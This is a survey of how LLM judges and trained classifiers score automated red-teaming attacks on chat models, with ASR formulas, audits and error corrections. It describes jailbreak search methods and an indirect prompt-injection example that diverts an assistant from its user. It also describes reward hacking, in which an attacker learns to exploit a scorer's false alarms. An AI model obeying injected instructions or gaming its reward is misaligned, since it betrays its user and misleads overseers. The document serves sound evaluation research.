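# LLM judges and trained classifiers as scorers in automated red-teaming

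## How automated red-teaming works and what scores it

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to search for prompts that make another misbehave. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and red-teaming tests how well that training holds against someone trying to get around it. Human testers did this work first, but they are expensive and cover only the cases they think of. A model can write hundreds of thousands of test prompts. Nobody can read that many answers, so a program called the scorer has to determine which attempts succeeded.

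Most scorers are either LLM judges or trained classifiers. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given written grading instructions but has not been trained for the task. A trained classifier is a model fitted on labelled examples to mark responses as harmful or harmless. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 39 (51%) used classifiers and 35 (46%) used LLM judges, with some using both. Fourteen papers searched responses for stock refusal phrases, and thirteen had people label the responses.

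### One turn of the loop

The attacker is the model that writes the attacks, and the target is the model being attacked, also called the defender when it is being trained to resist attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic loop. The attacker generates a test prompt, the target answers it, and a scorer picks out the prompts that led to a harmful answer.

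Suppose the goal is to make an assistant urge its user to exercise daily when the user has asked about something else, a harmless example from *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024). An assistant that does this has taken instructions from someone other than its user, which is a failure even though the advice is good.

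1. The attacker writes a short text meant to bring this about, and the researchers place it in a web page that the target will read.
2. The target reads the page and answers the user.
3. The scorer receives the answer with the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" and returns a number, say 0.9.
4. A reinforcement-learning step makes the attacker more likely to write texts like this one. After a score of 0.1 it would have made them less likely.

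Step 4 differs between methods. Some have the attacker revise its last attempt based on the target's answer, without changing the attacker's weights. Others use a scorer only at the end, to count successful attacks. For example, GCG, one of the 18 methods that *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared on a common benchmark, alters a string of characters until the target becomes likely to begin its answer with an agreeing phrase.

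*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) turned the reinforcement-learning version of the loop into a standard framework. A starting prompt comes from a dataset, the attacker writes an adversarial prompt, the target responds, and a "judge system" writes a report on the exchange. A buffer stores all four items, and a separate reward system turns them into numbers. The judge system can hold several models. In the paper's experiments, a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward and a gibberish detector supplied a penalty. Another part of the reward needs no scorer and rewards the attacker for prompts unlike the earlier ones in the buffer, because an attacker that has found one winning pattern tends to repeat it.

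In this framework, a classifier's score can go straight into the reward, but a judge writes text, so the system needs an extractor to pull out a number, and extraction can fail. *ACEA* (2026), an arena that pits attacking models against defending ones, substitutes a conservative default score whenever the judge's output is malformed. Zheng and colleagues ran only small classifiers, with GPT-2, an old and small model, as both attacker and target, so their results provide little evidence about using judges as rewards.

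### Reward and measurement

Inside the loop the scorer's output is a reward. Once the search is over, a scorer has a second job, which is to count how many attacks worked. The result is the attack success rate (ASR), which Mazeika and colleagues write as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target's answer to one of them, y is the behaviour the attacker wanted, and c is a scorer that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

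This formula counts attack prompts, but many published figures count harmful requests for which at least one of several attempts succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a well-known comparison in which one method had a single try per request and the other had 392, with reported success rates of 31% and 89% respectively. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could produce a gap of that size. They also sent 160 unaltered requests, with no attack method applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. Some of those requests were mild enough that answering them broke no policy, which inflates the figure, but even a much lower figure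 would make repetition competitive with elaborate attacks.

Using the same scorer to train an attacker and to measure its success is circular. In training, the attacker learns to draw out whatever answers the scorer rates highly, including harmless ones that it wrongly flags. If the same scorer does the final count, it flags those answers again, and each mistake enters the attack success rate (ASR) as a success. A high ASR could then reflect a weak target or a weak scorer. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge this risk of reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. They trained an attacker to draw unsafe answers out of GPT-4 Turbo, with OpenAI's Moderation API, a trained classifier for screening text, as the only scorer. The attacker succeeded 96% of the time when graded by the same API, but 0% of the time when graded by questions about the specific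 request it was supposed to pursue. Part of that gap arises because the two scorers measure different things and the attacker was never rewarded for keeping to the request, but the 96% figure alone would not have shown that it had ignored its instructions.

The usual remedy is a held-out scorer, which is kept out of training and used only for the final measurement. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier methods had been graded on the same metric they optimised, and they supplied two classifiers to prevent this. The test classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B. The validation classifier, for use inside attacks, is a Mistral 7B fine-tuned on half of the test classifier's training data. Against human labels, the test classifier made 41 errors and the validation classifier made 51, with 26 answers misclassified by both. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two distinct enough to keep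 the final measurement valid. But the overlap is large, and about half of the mistakes that an attacker could exploit in the validation classifier would also get past the test classifier.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that the attack success rate was only modestly lower when one classifier picked the most promising of many answers and another graded it than when one classifier did both. This is limited reassurance, because the two classifiers had the same training recipe and data from the same distribution, so they probably shared many errors. Picking among finished answers also puts less optimization pressure on a scorer than training against it does.

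It is cheaper to check a judge's verdicts afterward. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a red-teaming benchmark for software agents, used Anthropic's Haiku as both attacker and judge, then had GPT-5.4 re-grade 178 of the stored attempts. The two judges agreed on 89% of the three-way verdicts (success, partial, fail). They disagreed about whether any harm had occurred on 14 attempts, and in 11 of those only GPT-5.4 found harm. Haiku had therefore not favored its own attacks, although two language models can make the same mistakes, which comparing their verdicts would not reveal.

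### How each kind arrives at a number

An LLM judge reads the exchange and writes a grade. The StrongREJECT judge, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, receives the forbidden request, the target's answer and a rubric. It first writes out its reasoning. It then states whether the target refused (1 or 0) and grades the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. A program rescales the two grades to run from 0 to 1 and computes

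score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer that does not refuse and gets a 4 for specificity (rescaled to 0.75) and a 5 for convincingness (rescaled to 1) scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875. A refusal scores 0 regardless of its other grades, and so does an answer that does not refuse but has no substance.

A trained classifier returns a probability. Many recent ones are language models that answer in a single word, and the probability comes from how likely the model finds each possible word. For *ShieldGemma* (2024), a family of classifiers built on Google's Gemma 2, the Google team asks whether a text violates a stated principle and computes

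(exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

where LL is the log-likelihood of the word, T sets how sharply the score separates the two answers, and α pulls it towards one half. With the team's test settings, T = 1 and α = 0, this is simply p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)). If the model gives "Yes" a 6% chance, "No" a 2% chance and the rest to other words, the score is 0.75.

A system may transform the classifier's probability before passing it to the attacker. Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − r), where r is the classifier's probability that the answer is offensive. This formula gives 0.69 at r = 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99. The attacker therefore gains most from answers that the classifier is nearly certain are offensive, so it matters a good deal whether the classifier is right about them.

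The output format does not separate the two kinds of scorer, however. A general model also gives a probability for its first word, and the ShieldGemma team used that probability to score with GPT-4 as a baseline. In the exercise example, a model with no training as a grader returns the probability of "yes" for each yes/no question. A classifier can also take written instructions. Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*) is a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on human labels, and its prompt contains a list of forbidden categories that the user can replace with another. The HarmBench classifier's prompt contains many grading rules.

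A trained classifier has been trained on labelled examples for this task and an LLM judge has only been prompted, but the names don't reliably show which is which. Many researchers call Llama Guard or the HarmBench classifier an "LLM judge". *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lists the fine-tuned HarmBench classifier under "Judges", next to a prompted GPT-4.1-mini that it calls "LLM Classifier". Beutel and colleagues call their prompted graders "rule-based rewards".

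The labels used to train a classifier may themselves come from an LLM judge. To build the HarmBench classifier, Mazeika and colleagues first tuned prompts for GPT-4 until its verdicts agreed well with human labels. They then had GPT-4 and the classifier grade 10,000 to 15,000 new answers, added the answers they disagreed on to the training data with GPT-4's labels, and retrained. They repeated this 15 times. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues likewise fine-tuned the small model Gemma 2B on about 15,000 responses graded by their own rubric judge. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how safety training survives further fine-tuning, ran both the rubric judge and the fine-tuned classifier and got largely the same patterns. This shows that the classifier reproduces the judge's verdicts faithfully, but it does little to confirm that those verdicts are correct, because a classifier trained on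 them also learns the judge's mistakes. By contrast, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were trained on labels from people.

### Choices that do not depend on the kind

Two LLM judges can differ in several ways, as can two classifiers, and it is easy to mistake one of these differences for a difference between judges and classifiers.

A graded score needs a cutoff before it can yield an attack success rate (ASR). Wan and colleagues took one judge's grades on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted a 3 or more as success, which gave an ASR of 4.6%. Counting only a 5, as some researchers do, lowered the ASR to 1.3%. With a judge that graded from 0 to 10, the ASR hardly changed with the cutoff (5.6% to 6.2%), because nearly all the grades were at the two ends of the scale. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses quite a low cutoff, counting any StrongREJECT score above 0.25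 as a successful attack.

A **point-wise** scorer grades one response on its own. A **pairwise** scorer compares two and chooses the more harmful one, or the safer one when training a defender. Pairwise choices can guide a search or a training run, which only require a judgment of which attempt was better. But they can't produce an attack success rate (ASR) without a fixed reference point, because the more harmful of two responses may still be a refusal.

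Some scorers check for harm in general, and others check for one stated goal. Llama Guard checks whether a text falls into any of its forbidden categories. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer is an instance of one named behaviour, so a harmful answer on another subject does not count. When the target is an agent that uses tools, the goal is sometimes concrete enough for an ordinary program to check. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents, uses logs and tool calls to score 10 of 25 attack types and an LLM judge to score the other 15, with a success criterion written for each scenario.

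A scorer of attacks has to look at the response, because an attack fails if the model refuses the harmful request. Inan and colleagues made prompt classification and response classification separate tasks, with a different instruction for each. But *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that when the response was replaced with a blank space, the verdicts of Llama Guard models still depended heavily on whether the user's prompt was safe. A scorer like this can count an attack as successful because the prompt sounds dangerous. Hiding the prompt can also cause errors. In a comparison by Wan and colleagues, the Moderation API received only the response and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

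### Early history, 2022 to 2024

The first attackers trained this way used classifiers as scorers. In 2022 Perez and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, attacked a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and scored its replies with a 1.4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect offensive language in dialogue. Half a million untargeted questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that to over 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the same word. The same classifier provided the training reward and measured the final rate of offensive replies. Perez and colleagues warned that if a classifier produces many false positives, the replies it flags should be treated only as candidates for other classifiers or people to check. They considered false negatives worse, because those failures are missed altogether.

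Prompted graders spread in 2023. They needed no labelled data, and one model could grade any request a researcher described. Mazeika and colleagues listed nine evaluation set-ups from papers up to early 2024. Five used a prompted language model, two used a fine-tuned classifier, one used phrase matching and one used human grading. Some of the five prompted models received a description of the behaviour the attacker wanted, while others had to infer it from the exchange.

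At the end of 2024, Beutel and colleagues automated the writing of the criteria too. No single grader could cover the goals of indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or a tool's output divert the target from its user. For example, a pirate-style reply is a failure unless the user asked for one. So they had a language model write goals in bulk, each with a matching criterion, and turned every criterion into a yes/no question for an LLM judge. On goals kept out of training, an attacker without this training succeeded 2% of the time and the trained versions 32% to 42%, although the final grader was again the kind that had supplied the reward. For unsafe content, they averaged the goal-specific score with the Moderation API's. The attacker then mostly optimized for the Moderation score and met the stated goals only 3% to 15% of the time, as judged by the goal-specific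 questions.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

A scorer can miss a successful attack or flag a harmless response, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Wan and colleagues had one person label 1,040 answers to GCG attacks, of which 48 were true successes, and ran eight scorers on the same answers. The table gives the counts for three of the scorers and the rates calculated from them.

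| Scorer | Successes flagged | Successes missed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 3 | 20 | 972 | 69% | 94% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 21 | 6 | 986 | 82% | 56% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o judge, yes/no verdict with stated criteria | 39 | 9 | 8 | 984 | 83% | 81% | 0.8% |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, which was 45 of 65 for Llama Guard 3. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the scorer flags, here 45 of 48. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 20 of 992. With only 48 harmful responses, each additional miss lowers recall by about two percentage points. A different annotator might also have labeled some responses differently.

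Llama Guard 3 flagged just 2% of the harmless answers, yet nearly a third of its alarms were false, because harmless answers outnumbered successes by about twenty to one. Precision therefore falls as a target gets safer, even if the scorer stays the same. Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely for each request. If errors were independent, a scorer with a 2% false positive rate would flag at least one of 50 harmless answers to the same request 64% of the time, and a best-of-50 attack success rate would then count that request as a successful attack.

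The judge in the last row flagged 47 answers, one fewer than the true number, but got 17 individual verdicts wrong. Its nine misses and eight false alarms almost cancelled out in the ASR. When such errors don't cancel out, a researcher who knows both error rates for the target can correct the total. But an attacker in training receives the verdicts one at a time, so it would have been rewarded for each of the eight false alarms.

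## What audits against human labels show

Wan and colleagues checked eight scorers on answers to a single attack, and only 48 of those answers were true successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared one trained classifier with three prompted judges on a set with many more harmful answers, drawn from many attacks and targets. Depending on the scorer, the attack success rate (ASR) for the same answers would have ranged from 3% to 53%.

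### One classifier and three small judges

The set contains 596 answers that the HarmBench developers collected to validate their classifier. Three people labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority vote as the correct label. The classifier was HarmBench's test classifier, and the judges were three general chat models. Each judge received the harmful request, the answer, and a yes/no question about whether the answer complied by providing harmful content.

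| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Answers flagged (derived) | ASR it would report (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini judge | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |
| Human majority vote | – | – | 270 | 45% |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper itself. Gao reports that the Phi judge caught 175 harmful answers. Dividing 175 by the recall of 0.648 gives 270 harmful answers in the set, or 45% of 596. Dividing 175 by the precision of 0.810 gives 216 flagged answers, or 36%. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the counts give the same accuracies that Gao reports.

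The classifier missed only 7 of the 270 harmful answers but flagged 52 of the 326 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 16%. The two Qwen judges almost never flagged a harmless answer, but they missed 223 and 254 of the harmful ones. Gao concludes that the two kinds of scorer make opposite kinds of errors. That describes the Qwen judges well, but the Phi judge made both kinds, missing 95 harmful answers and flagging 41 harmless ones.

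The comparison favours the classifier, because its developers built the test set and trained the classifier on their own definition of a successful attack. The judges have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their prompt, although Mazeika and colleagues had needed to tune prompts even for GPT-4. Gao tested no frontier model. The low recall is therefore evidence about small judges given a generic prompt, but only weak evidence about prompted judges in general. Gao also found that changes that left the harm in place overturned the judges' verdicts far more easily than the classifier's, although the classifier also failed against an attack that had access to its weights.

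Newer models of similar size have the same weakness. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) put a similar yes/no question to Qwen 3.5 9B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 12B, and compared the verdicts with human labels from HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The judges' F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low, ranged from 0.03 to 0.65 on the HarmBench answers and from 0.07 to 0.58 on the StrongREJECT answers. A simple search for refusal phrases beat all three models on the HarmBench answers, with an F1 of 0.74. In Gao's audit, the judges had an F1 of 0.11 to 0.72 and the classifier 0.90.

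Part of the trouble lies in the question. Davis and colleagues also split the judgment into smaller tasks for the same three models:

1. One call reads only the answer and writes down the request that it would satisfy.
2. Another call writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
3. Five further calls each compare this reconstruction and one decoy with the original request, and choose the one that asks for the same thing, or neither.
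4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the five comparisons.

This raised F1 to 0.54–0.79 on the HarmBench answers and 0.61–0.69 on the StrongREJECT ones. The procedure almost never labels a refusal as a success, but it misses many successes. On a third labelled set, the models could not recover the request from about 40% of the answers that fulfilled it.

Davis and colleagues write that they left trained classifiers out of the comparison because the developers had trained them on the same labelled answers. If that is true of the HarmBench classifier, Gao's figures for it are too favourable.

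### Judges built on larger models

Larger models do much better when prompted. In *TRAP*, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) had three people label a set of answers without seeing automated verdicts, then compared nine scorers with the majority vote. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless answers that a scorer passes. A scorer that flags everything gets 0.5. GPT-5.2 with a yes/no prompt scored 0.922, and the HarmBench classifier scored 0.921.

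The published percentages fit a set of 120 answers, 55 of them harmful, which is enough to work out each scorer's errors. The table shows five of the nine scorers.

| Scorer | Balanced accuracy | Harmful answers caught, of 55 (derived) | Harmless answers flagged, of 65 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judge | 0.922 | 49 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.921 | 48 | 2 |
| GPT-4 judge, scale of 1 to 10, only a 10 counts | 0.822 | 38 | 3 |
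| Llama Guard 4 classifier | 0.729 | 54 | 34 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.642 | 52 | 43 |

GPT-5.2, the best judge, and the HarmBench classifier made nine errors each. The other classifier, Llama Guard 4, did much worse. It caught all but one of the harmful answers but flagged more than half of the harmless ones. GPT-4 missed 17 harmful answers, though the strict cutoff may explain some of those misses.

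Claude Opus 5 was also among the nine, but its provider's platform refused to process part of the sample. The model flagged only 5% of the answers, and Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh give no accuracy for it. A developer who uses a hosted model as a scorer has to plan for missing verdicts, because a program that records them as failed attacks will lower the ASR.

Most other evidence on large judges comes from short checks that researchers ran to justify the judge in a study of something else. A judge that failed its check would probably not have appeared in the paper, so these results are likely to be better than average. Many of them use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

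κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human labeller agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *RedDarwin* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed with one annotator on 95 of 100 answers and with the other on 96, and judged attacks successful slightly more often than either annotator did.

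An old version of GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts on 92% of answers in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). It missed 13.2% of the harmful answers and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. The experts' agreement with one another was 93%, which left little room for a scorer to do better. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 was right on 96 of 100 answers, but the three annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the sample probably contained few borderline cases.

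The same model can come first in one check and last in another. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI companions, uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its judge because that model's kappa with human labels was 0.95, against 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The ASR based on Sonnet 5's labels was 18.65%, close to the human figure of 17.27%. But in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), Sonnet 5 agreed with human labels on only 82% of 200 answers, behind Llama Guard 2 (84.5%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (91%) and GPT-4o-mini (93%). The two papers used different material and rubrics, so neither result settles how good a judge Sonnet 5 is. Still, a newer model is not necessarily a better judge, and a check on one kind of material is a poor guide to how a judge will do on another.

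A judge can also do well on average but poorly on safe targets. When the target in *CompanionSafe* was Gemini 3.8 Flash, people found 4.65% of the dialogues unsafe. GPT-4o flagged a similar share, 5.47%, but its kappa was only 0.11, so most of the dialogues it flagged were ones people had judged safe. Sonnet 5's kappa on this target was 0.79, although its ASR of 6.98% was 1.5 times the human figure. With about 130 dialogues per target, that gap is only three dialogues.

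In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, 100 of which it had flagged as harmful and 100 of which it had passed. People labelled 112 of the 200 harmful. With 14 disagreements in all, the judge must have missed 13 harmful answers and raised one false alarm. The paper describes the resulting underestimate of harm as mild, but it could be large for a well-defended model, because the judge passes most of such a model's answers. If the judge flagged 5% of a model's answers and 13% of the rest were also harmful, the true rate would be about 17%.

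Agreement was lower in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), which is about personalised safety in models that read images. The judge, GPT-5, had a kappa of 0.68 with human annotators, compared with 0.82 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.83 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers take the agreement among models as further support for the judge, but it could equally mean that the models share a view of safety that the annotators do not hold.

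A scorer can disagree with human labels without being wrong. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, point out that the disagreement may reflect different definitions of safe and unsafe. They also warn that high agreement on standard test sets may not carry over to other material. An audit can distinguish a mistake from a difference in definition only if the annotators and the scorer used the same written criteria.

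### Answers that another scorer had already flagged

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found much worse performance, with the four scorers they tested doing little better than chance. All four were trained classifiers (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis Guard and JailJudge), although the paper's subtitle refers to LLM judges. The study did not test any general model prompted to grade.

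The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier scored the answers, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, whether or not the content would have worked in practice. A review of 90 of the hired annotators' labels found 95% agreement on whether the answer was harmful, so label noise cannot explain the poor results.

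Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the set, when they are 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that answers became rarer as the harm rating rose. If so, people thought that nearly four in five of the answers flagged by the StrongREJECT classifier were harmless.

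For the main test, Schwinn and colleagues used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scorers' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% in a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On answers to unaltered harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly scored 45% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

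A different cutoff would not have helped much. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a scorer gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. It was lowest for a version of GCG that uses a scorer's verdicts to guide its search.

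The StrongREJECT filter accounts for much of the difference from other audits. Most answers in a red-teaming run are plain refusals, which are easy to score, and the filter removed them. Suppose a run produces 900 plain refusals and 100 doubtful answers. A scorer that is right about every refusal and half of the doubtful answers is 95% accurate overall but no better than chance on the doubtful ones. One trained classifier had also already scored every harmless answer in the set as harmful, and other classifiers are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

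The result therefore concerns hard cases, but in a long search they can determine the ASR. In this study, best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, made up to 10,000 attempts per request, enough for even rare false alarms to occur. In the example Schwinn and colleagues highlight, best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful when they multiplied each attack's ASR by the scorer's precision.

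They recommend collecting several flagged answers for a request before counting it as a success. If each flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, ten would include at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. But false alarms on the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

Combining the scorers did not solve the problem. Their average score had no clear relation to the human ratings, and on some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. The researchers also checked individual scorers on answers that all the others had got wrong. Accuracy fell from 54% to 17% for one scorer and by nearly 30 points for two others, whereas it would have stayed the same if the scorers' errors were independent. Because the scorers make such similar mistakes, a vote among them adds little.

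Human ratings of how harmful the answers were stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimized. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that these attacks break down the target's refusals without making the content that follows more harmful. The filter limits this finding too, because it had already removed most refusals. Later attempts may still have produced harmful answers more often, even if the flagged answers were no more harmful than earlier ones.

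### Correcting an attack success rate

Both Gao and Schwinn et al. correct an ASR by multiplying it by the scorer's precision. Gao's classifier flagged 52.9% of the answers with a precision of 0.835, which gives a corrected ASR of 44.1%, close to the human figure of 45.3%. This correction removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the scorer missed. Gao's classifier missed very few, so the omission hardly matters there. For the Qwen2.5 7B judge, the same correction would lower an ASR of 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the true rate.

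Multiplying by precision has another weakness, which is that it works only at the base rate where the precision was measured. A figure from a set with 45% harmful answers is far too high for a target that rarely gives way. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate. The expected ASR is

reported ASR = recall × true ASR + false positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

and solving for the true ASR gives

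true ASR = (reported ASR − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed it for LLM judges, but it works the same way for classifiers.

Suppose that Gao's classifier, with a recall of 0.974 and a false positive rate of about 0.16, scores a target whose true ASR is 2%. It would report

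0.974 × 0.02 + 0.16 × 0.98 = 0.176, or 17.6%.

- Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 gives 14.7%, more than seven times the true figure. At this base rate only 11% of the flagged answers are harmful, so the right multiplier would have been 0.11.
- The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.176 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16) = 0.02, or 2%.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the gap between the scorer's rate and the human rate on a labelled sample and subtracts it from the reported ASR. In Gao's set the classifier's rate was about 7.5 points too high, so this method would lower 17.6% to 10.1%. It needs labelled answers with the same base rate as the answers under test.

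*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 human choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers varied the mix of labels in the calibration set, the labelled sample used to measure the scorer's errors. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Their own method was off by up to 14 points, but it needed fewer labels for the same precision when the calibration mix matched that of the data being scored. The data cover preferences rather than harm, but the mathematics is the same.

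### Where the correction breaks down

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the scorer has the same recall and false positive rate on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The HarmBench classifier's rates have varied widely between audits:

| Audit | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 56% | 0.6% |
| Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (derived) | 87% | 3% |
| Gao | 97% | 16% |

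Different annotators and criteria may explain part of this, but it can still greatly distort a correction. In the audit by Wan and colleagues, the ASR was 3.2% by the classifier and 4.6% by human labels. Correcting the 3.2% with Gao's error rates gives about −16%, which is impossible.

A scorer with the same accuracy on two targets can still make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both targets have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each target, the measured ASR averages 60% for one and 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which two scorers often misclassified a safe behaviour distinctive to Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method.

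The correction divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate, so it also becomes unstable when that difference is small. On a set that is half harmful, like that of Schwinn and colleagues, an accuracy of 57% corresponds to a difference of 0.14. Dividing by 0.14 makes any error in the reported ASR about seven times as large.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a corrected comparison of two models can point confidently in the wrong direction when it uses the same error rates for both. This happened in a test on biology exam questions, where one judge's difference was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler recommends measuring the difference for each model first, and found prediction-powered inference more stable when the judge is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026)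 derives the same Rogan–Gladen formula and, according to Fiedler, found prediction-powered inference more efficient.

These formulas apply to single answers. If a request counts as a success when any of 50 attempts works, the researcher needs the scorer's error rates for whole requests.

Finally, the error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected ASR as

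[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

where p is the reported ASR on n answers and θ is the corrected ASR. The false positive rate f comes from m₀ harmless labelled answers, and the recall r from m₁ harmful ones. In the example with a true ASR of 2%, Gao's 326 harmless answers would leave a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 7%, even with unlimited answers from the target. Narrowing it to one point either side would take about 7,500 harmless labelled answers.

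Labelling the target's answers directly can take fewer labels than correcting a scorer. If people labelled a random 596 answers, the interval around an estimate of 2% would be about one percentage point either side. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a corrected judge with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate gives a more precise estimate than the same number of direct labels only if the true ASR is between about 6% and 94%. A corrected scorer is therefore most useful for targets that fail fairly often. For a target that rarely fails, it saves labels only if the same error rates hold for many targets, which a developer would need further labels to check.

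## How steady the scores are when wording, model or rubric changes

Whether a scorer's error rates carry over to new answers depends partly on reward stability, which has three senses. A scorer can be stable in that it returns the same score when it is given the same answer again, that it returns the same score after a change that leaves the harm as it was, such as a change of tone, or that its scores keep their meaning while a model trains on them. The first two senses matter for any attack success rate (ASR). The third matters only once training begins, because training changes which answers the scorer receives.

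### Scoring the same answer twice

A trained classifier usually computes its probability without any randomness, so the same text gets almost exactly the same score each time. An LLM judge that writes out its reasoning draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, and a different word early on can lead to a different grade. Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes it always choose the most likely word, which removes most but not all of this variation.

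Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how often judges' verdicts still change at temperature zero. They had 11 prompted judges choose the safer answer in each of 2,303 pairs, then repeated the run. Mixtral 8x7B changed none of its verdicts, GPT-4o changed 3.1% and GPT-4 Turbo 5.7%. Verdicts change partly because servers process requests in batches and run slightly different code depending on the batch. This creates tiny numerical differences, which change a verdict only when the judge rates the two answers about equally safe. The changes largely cancelled out, and win rates moved by no more than 0.6 percentage points. An attack success rate (ASR) should be similarly steady between runs, although the individual verdicts that an attacker trains on are less steady.

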